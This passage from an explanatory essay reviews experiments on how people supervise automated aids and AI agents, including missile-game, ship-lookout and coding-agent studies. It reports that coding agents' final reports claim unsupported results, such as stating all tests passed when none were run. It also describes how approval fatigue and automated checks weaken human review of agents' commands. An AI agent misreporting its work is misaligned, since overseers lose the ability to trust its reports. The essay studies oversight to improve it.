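An experimenter who tested only the steady aid would find that over-reliance in haze barely worsens the joint result. With a camera-based aid, over-reliance would do more harm in haze than in clear weather.

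In haze, the lookout should rely more on the steady aid but less on the impaired one. They should follow the steady aid in 94% of cases in haze, up from 84% in clear view, and the impaired aid in only 68%. A person who has learned to rely more on an aid when visibility drops will therefore make the wrong adjustment if the aid is impaired too. They can't tell this from the haze alone, so they need to know how the aid senses its surroundings or have a warning that works.

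The calculation assumes that the lookout's errors and the aid's are still unrelated in haze. That is doubtful, because a grey boat against a grey sea is hard for both to detect. If they tend to miss the same boats, the lookout can correct fewer of the aid's errors, so copying the aid reduces accuracy by less than the table shows. But the pair does worse than it would if their errors were unrelated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Since neither is then a good check on the other, the sensible response is to slow the ship down, which isn't an option in an experiment that offers only "boat" and "no boat".

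Some real aids have sensors that work where eyes don't, such as radar in fog, and an agent that stays equally accurate as visibility falls is a fair model of those aids. Experimenters could test both kinds of aid in the missile game by giving some players the original agent and others one that detects only the missiles visible on the screen. Players who knew which agent they had should rely on the original more in the dark than in the light, and in the dark they should rely on the restricted agent less than on the original. If they relied on both equally, they would be responding to the darkness without considering what the agent could detect.

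## Do people check AI agents less when the work is out of sight?

Nobody appears to have repeated the dark-screen experiment with the language-model agents that people now use at work, which write code or operate a computer by themselves. People miss many of these agents' mistakes, including some that are on the screen in front of them. Experienced users let agents do more without asking permission, which could be complacency or a sensible response to agents that work well.

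### What the user doesn't see

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix how an online shop handles refunds, works on something else for half an hour, and comes back to a short report that the job is done. The developer hasn't seen the agent's intermediate steps and may not know which files it changed. If the developer was running three agents at once, they could have followed only one closely. A mistake with partial refunds may also go unnoticed until a customer asks for one.

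In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions from a public collection. The average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. This figure is low partly because each claim in a report could match only one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so the report could cover at most 7% of the log.

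Users don't need to know about most of an agent's steps to check its answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled 1,177 steps taken by web-browsing agents and found that only a quarter mattered for this.

More seriously, some reports make claims that the log doesn't support. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had never run any. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. These came from claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher.

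The missile game is only partly comparable to this situation. Darkness hid the task environment, and players could see more of it only by moving the crosshair. A developer who takes the time can usually open the files or the log, even after the agent has finished. The effort of checking and the effect of unseen errors could therefore matter in both cases. Lower confidence in one's own skill is a less likely explanation for developers, because hiding an agent's steps doesn't reduce their programming ability.

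The argument for relying on the aiming agent in the dark also depended on the agent being as accurate as before. A coding agent's accuracy varies from task to task, and the user may have little besides the agent's own report to judge it by.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The best-known usage figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 or more, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

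The approval and interruption figures could both reflect one change in how people supervise. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt. Looking only at approvals could therefore lead someone to conclude that experience makes people complacent, while looking only at interruptions could lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a beginner refuses six actions and interrupts five times in 100 turns, while an experienced user refuses none and interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts more but steps in less often overall, nine times compared with the beginner's 11.

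The agent's reliability wasn't constant in these data. Models improve, users learn which tasks suit the agent, and people who have bad experiences may stop before they reach 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves.

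Users may also save their attention for the work that needs it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 70.1% of survey respondents reported paying more attention when the work was important or risky. Rising approval may therefore be warranted, but the usage data can't show whether it is.

Approval rates will probably become even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would replace most approval requests in new sessions on several plans. A user who never approves an action by hand may now just be using the default setting.

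### Mistakes in plain view

Before the change, users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of its plans. The high approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic tested how people responded to a harmful one.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

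The testers could see the command, so hidden work can't explain these results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. The decline fits that description, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers. Unless Anthropic chose at random when to show the command, the testers who had got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

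The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, testers caught six. If the check is running, a user who reviews requests as these testers did adds almost no risk by no longer reviewing them. Approving everything without the check is much riskier.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose initial performance they kept the same for everyone. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and defective in the other four. In two of the defective tasks, the built-in checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, the defect was silent because the code passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

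Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one further check of their own on the agent's code in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that showed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant, as had happened in the life-support simulation.

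Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, although they were about equally likely to do some extra checking in both. They may have checked more carefully after learning that the agent was unreliable, but practice may also explain the improvement.

The experiment can't show that people check less when failures are hidden, because participants had to get the built-in checks to pass before moving on and so could not ignore a visible failure. It does show how misleading a passed check can be. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports, from interviews with 17 developers, that one of their shortcuts was treating test results as a guarantee of correct code.

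### Showing people more of the run

If people miss mistakes because they can't see enough of an agent's work, a better view should help them catch more. Three experiments tested this with recorded runs, so the agent did the same thing whichever display people used.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study of 12 people who supervised three tasks at once. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its steps as text and screenshots. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. In one, the log listed three items added to a shopping basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so we can't tell from the study whether working on several at once caused the mistakes.

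In the final experiment, 12 other people each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. The basic display listed every step. The improved one also listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence.

In the HANSEL experiment, 14 people judged eight answers from web agents and corrected any they thought were wrong. Everyone could see the agent's steps and links to the pages it had visited. For half the tasks, they also had live copies of the relevant pages, with the important parts highlighted.

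In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested TaskVM, a system with a live view of the task that shows what the user wants changed, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently contain. Thirty-seven people used both TaskVM and a chat interface with a video of the applications. They had to step in partway through, for example after a simulated colleague had created a conflicting record.

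| Experiment | Correct with the basic view | Correct with the fuller view | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 35 of 48 answers | 37 of 48 answers | More confidence, including in wrong judgements |
| *HANSEL* | 42 of 56 answers | 46 of 56 answers | About 37 seconds faster when correct |
| Yang and colleagues | 12 of 35 interventions | 12 of 35 interventions | Trust rose from 4.4 to 5.5 out of 7 |

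The fuller views made people faster, more confident or more trusting, but not clearly better at catching mistakes. Judging by the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the small gain in accuracy with the improved display came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. People were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers with the improved display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

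These experiments were too small to rule out a useful improvement. In the TaskVM experiment, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM by the end of the tasks, 18 only with the chat interface, and one with neither. If success had depended on skill or luck, some people should have succeeded with both. It may instead have depended on which task each person did with each interface, in which case the equal totals are weak evidence about the interfaces.

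Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how often people checked the agent's work. TaskVM gave people a fuller view and more control, including checkpoints they could return to, so the rise in trust may have come from being able to undo mistakes. In the missile game, by contrast, average trust was higher when players saw less.

Two other studies suggest that people can have trouble supervising an agent even while watching it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people overseeing agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. They couldn't see the agent's reasoning, so they concentrated on working out what it was doing and were more likely to overlook manipulative parts of the page. This resembles the attentional tunnelling that researchers found with augmented-reality displays.

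In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but people's success in correcting the visible ones did not improve as much. Because the agent's behaviour differed between strategies, the experiment can't isolate the effect of what people saw.

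### What nobody has tested

The evidence supports the claim that people often miss agents' mistakes and can be confident when they do. It is plausible, but not established, that they check less because the work is out of sight. Opening a log takes effort, and a user who never sees an agent's errors has little reason to look for them. But the three experiments with recorded runs did not test this directly, because they all added information to a display that already showed the agent's work, and none hid the steps from one group.

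To test the claim, researchers could give all participants the same finished code and final report from a recorded run. One group would see every step automatically, while the other would have to press a button to open the list of steps. Both groups would know how often the agent was right. The researchers would plant some defects that were visible in the finished code and others that only the steps would reveal, such as a test that the agent never ran.

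If hiding the steps makes people careless, the second group should also miss more defects in the finished code. If people are adjusting sensibly, they should open the list more often when the agent is less accurate or the work is riskier. A third group would review the code without the report or the steps, as a baseline.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the ones with recorded runs, which had between 12 and 37 participants. Suppose people catch 40% of the defects in the finished code when they can see the steps. With one defect per person, researchers would need about 350 people in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%.

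## What keeps people checking?

Besides giving people a fuller view of an agent's work, designers can display the agent's confidence level, let people see it fail during training, or require them to look at the evidence before accepting its answer. Any of these could reduce reliance without improving how well the person and the agent perform together.

Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right. Someone who accepts 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice makes 72 + 4 = 76 correct decisions. A stern warning might make them warier of all the advice, so they accept 80% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong. They would make 64 + 6 = 70 correct decisions. To judge a remedy, we need to know how it changes both rates.

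### Displays that explain the agent

In the 2022 version of the missile game, Daronnat and colleagues tested whether extra displays help people when clouds cover part of the screen. They divided 180 players into six groups of 30 and gave each group a different display. Everyone played four sessions: alone, with the aiming agent, with the display, and with both.

The table compares the two sessions with the agent. Each no-display figure is an average over two groups, so two rows share it.

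| Display | Dangerous missiles destroyed, without and with the display | Control time in seconds, without and with the display | Change in trust (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats | 85%, 85% | 22.4, 23.8 | −0.52 |
| Priority numbers | 85%, 88% | 22.4, 19.6 | −0.07 |
| Squares showing the agent's ranking | 87%, 88% | 19.6, 23.8 | −0.07 |
| Missile paths | 87%, 84% | 19.6, 22.7 | −0.20 |
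| Agent's planned route | 86%, 84% | 17.0, 16.7 | +0.38 |
| Performance graph | 86%, 87% | 17.0, 16.7 | +0.29 |

The agent helped a great deal, since people playing alone destroyed only 65% to 71% of the dangerous missiles. Adding a display changed the result by at most three percentage points, and no display was significantly better than another on this measure.

Players who saw the planned route steered significantly less than players with three of the other displays. The display may not explain this difference, because the route and graph groups probably relied on the agent more to begin with. They had steered for only 17 seconds on average without any display.

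Daronnat and colleagues conclude that showing players what the agent is doing improves performance, and that displays work better when they leave the decision to the player. Both conclusions rest mainly on sessions without the aiming agent, so they are weak evidence about how closely players monitored it.

Overload would be a natural explanation for the poor results in such a fast game, but workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. Players may also have found the displays ambiguous. When independent coders sorted players' comments, displays designed to explain the agent's reasons or plans drew almost the same mix of remarks as displays of its current actions. (The coders agreed with one another so rarely that this is weak evidence.)

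A simpler explanation is that most of the displays described the agent, while the players lacked information about the missiles. A line showing where the agent will go next doesn't reveal that a missile it has skipped is heading for a city behind a cloud.

### Explanations that people can compare with the task

An explanation is more useful when people can check it against something they can see. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, a fuller display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's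 graph.

With the fuller display, students decided faster and accepted more of the right advice, while their acceptance of wrong advice did not change significantly. They had therefore become better at telling right advice from wrong. An experimenter who measured only reliance would see it rise and might mistake this for complacency.

This kind of display depends on people being able to see the rain symbol on the map. If fog or a cloud hid it, nobody could tell that it was missing from the graph.

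According to slides from a National Academies event, 12 of 15 earlier studies of transparency found that it reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found that it increased the harm. But in a 2021 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, people with more transparent automation rejected less of its wrong advice. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues gave 90 people recommendations about traffic routes and found more complacent behaviour when the system gave its reasons. People may find a stated reason reassuring without checking it.

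### When the aid says how sure it is

Half of the students in the vehicle experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the experimenters had explained meant 90% and 60%. When the aid was only somewhat confident, these students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. But overall they did no better than students who saw no labels.

The students had little to gain from the labels, so they may not have used them badly. Suppose the ship's lookout has a radar that is right 75% of the time. With a clear view (d' = 2), the best possible joint score is 87.3%. If labels also show which half of the radar's reports are 90% reliable and which half are 60% reliable, the best possible score rises to only 88.8%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points that an experiment could easily miss.

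A lookout who can see nothing would do better to follow a report that is only 60% reliable than to guess, so confidence ratings help such a person only if they show when to reject the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter in which the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. If there are two possible answers and both confidence levels are equally common, someone who always follows such an aid is right 57% of the time. Someone who chooses the other answer whenever the aid's confidence is low is right 82% of the time.

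Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An automated aid advised them and was right on 24 of the 32 problems that required a turn. Half of the students saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. Those students followed 75.3% of the advice, compared with 72.2% for the others, and their manoeuvres were no safer. They also followed more of the wrong advice (60.6% against 51.3%), although the difference could easily be due to chance.

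The ratings were in the right order but badly understated how much the aid's accuracy varied.

| Problem | Aid was right | Confidence it displayed | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 59% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

A student who believed the display would think the aid was only slightly worse on hard problems than on easy ones, so the experiment is a poor test of whether accurate ratings would help.

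Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on the aid more when problems were hard, as the lookout should in fog, but the students relied on it less. The researchers suggest that the students learned from their scores that the aid made more mistakes on hard problems. If so, they adjusted in the right direction.

We can't tell whether participants adjusted by the right amount, because nobody did the task without the aid. Pharmer and colleagues link the lower compliance to less safe manoeuvres, but the ships in the hard problems were already on closer courses.

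Explaining the aid beforehand was more promising. In the first experiment, 72 students learned that the aid took the rules for avoiding collisions into account. They followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, which went against those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They also followed less of its wrong advice (68% compared with 85%). However, the researchers had also changed how the aid reached its recommendations, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

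### A heartbeat in the fog

Uncertainty displays may be more useful when people are busy with something else and need to know when to look up. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while participants solved visual puzzles on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about a kilometre to 91 metres at its thickest.

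Half of the drivers had a display with a beating heart that represented the system's uncertainty. It beat 50 times a minute in good visibility and 140 times in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red whenever the rate went up. At the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car signaled the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

Drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, solved fewer puzzles and spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road. The other drivers saw the same fog, but their trust ratings hardly changed. They may not have realised that fog could impair the car's sensors as well as their own view.

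The display also led to safer takeovers. Drivers who had it came within 2.8 seconds of a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it, and swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the advantage probably came from knowing more about the traffic beforehand. When the experimenters stopped the simulation midway and asked about the surroundings, these drivers answered more questions correctly.

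Drivers spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at the display. With it, they reported more effort and solved fewer puzzles, even when visibility was good. Kunze and colleagues suggest using signals that people can notice without looking straight at them.

The car failed only once, when the heart on the display was beating fastest, so the experiment didn't test how drivers respond to a failure when the heart is beating slowly. A driver who has learned to look up when the heart speeds up might be especially slow to notice a failure in clear weather. Tests of such displays need to include failures that occur without a warning from the display.

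### Practice with an aid that fails

Telling people that an aid can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use the diagnostic aid in the life-support simulation. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while others heard only that it might. Those who had seen failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to show how well the training prevents such errors.

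The later experiment with 88 students provides better evidence. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), half of the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The difference is only just significant (exact test, p ≈ 0.05).

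The early failure made students check more of the necessary readings, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. The effect also seems to have lasted. Two of the 22 students who saw 20 correct diagnoses between the two failures accepted the second wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 22 who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no earlier failure. But with so few errors, we can't tell whether the benefit had begun to fade.

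According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the results from the life-support simulation suggest that the right training can reduce it.

People seem to learn about the particular failure they experience. Bahner and colleagues trained some participants with an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults, and only told others that failures might occur. When no alarm was showing, the trained group later looked at the system's readings about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 times for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the trained group failed to notice, compared with 80% of the others. At the second missed fault, when the others had also experienced a failure, the figures were 18% and 22%.

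But neither group was better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Training for poor visibility should therefore include the failures that poor visibility hides. A player who has practised correcting bad aims on a clear screen may not think to look for missiles that the agent fails to target when visibility is poor.

Training can also make people too suspicious. Suppose the lookout sees so many staged failures that they believe the radar is right only 60% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. They would overrule it too readily, and the joint score would fall from 89% to 87% in clear view and from 80% to 74% in fog. Excessive distrust does more harm in fog because the lookout has little other information. After showing people failures, trainers should tell them how often the aid fails in normal use.

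### Deciding first or looking first

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the aid's. This lowers reliance, but in Fogliato's radiology experiment, people agreed less with the AI even when it was right. Committing first worked better for the brain teasers in *Thinking Twice*, perhaps because trying a puzzle shows people what to ask the aid for, while a quick judgement about a scan doesn't.

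Requiring a judgement also takes time, and that time improves decisions least when the person can see little. Suppose the lookout needs ten seconds to reach their own view in each of 100 cases, or about 17 minutes in all. In clear weather, an ideal lookout would make about nine more correct decisions than one who copied the radar, so each extra correct decision would take roughly two minutes. At a d' of 1, each would take about 12 minutes, and in thick fog about 17 hours.

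If the information is hidden but still obtainable, requiring people to look at it makes more sense. A player of the darkened missile game could press a key to light up the screen, and a developer could open the agent's log. If ten seconds of looking raised the lookout's d' from 0.5 to 2, the best possible score would rise from 80% to 89%.

Confidence ratings could show people which reports to check. When the lookout has a clear view, checking can raise accuracy by only three percentage points if the report is 90% reliable, but by about 25 if it is 60% reliable. A system could therefore require a check only when its confidence rating is low. This would work only if the ratings were accurate, which is doubtful when the aid's view of the task is also obscured.

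The vehicle experiment offers limited support for this idea. Students slowed down when the aid was less confident, which suggests they examined its advice more closely. But the fuller display did not help them more in those cases than when the aid was highly confident.

In the life-support simulation, people could open the right information without taking it in. The system could ask them to enter the nitrogen flow's value before they send a repair order, instead of making them click on it. Someone who remembered the flow as normal would then have to look again. Nobody has tested this in the simulation, and people might still copy a number without considering what it means.

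### Acting without hiding anything

People steered more and had better recall when the top half of the missile screen was hidden, so people may check more when they have to act. But hiding part of a task to keep people alert would be a strange way to design a real system, because it also removes information they may need.

Giving people more to do doesn't by itself keep them checking. In the life-support simulation, students were prone to accept wrong diagnoses even when they had to plan and carry out the repairs themselves, because they could do a repair without finding out whether the diagnosis was correct. Similarly, players of the missile game have to fire every shot, but they can fire wherever the agent is aiming.

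To keep people checking, a task has to make them use the information that would reveal the agent's mistakes. In the missile game, the agent could move the crosshair close to a missile and let the player choose the final aiming point, so the player would have to work out where the missile was heading. The game could also leave every fifth missile to the player, with the whole screen in view, to make them look beyond the agent's target. Both changes might improve monitoring but lower the score, because they would leave less time for other missiles.

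Experimenters could first test whether having less time kept players alert, as Daronnat suggested. On a clear screen, both the player and the agent could see missiles appear halfway down instead of at the top. Players would have as little warning as when the top half was hidden, but the agent could no longer pull the crosshair toward missiles that players couldn't see. If players then steered no more than usual, the extra steering in the original experiment probably came from bringing the crosshair back down.

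If players did steer more, that still wouldn't prove they were monitoring the agent more closely, because the agent would also have less time to help. The experimenters would need to make the agent aim badly at some times and well at others, then count how many of the bad and good aims players changed. They would also need people to play alone with the same short warning. If players corrected more of the bad aims without spoiling more of the good ones, a designer could try to get the same effect by having the agent wait briefly before it moves. Players would then have to choose a target themselves while they could still see everything.
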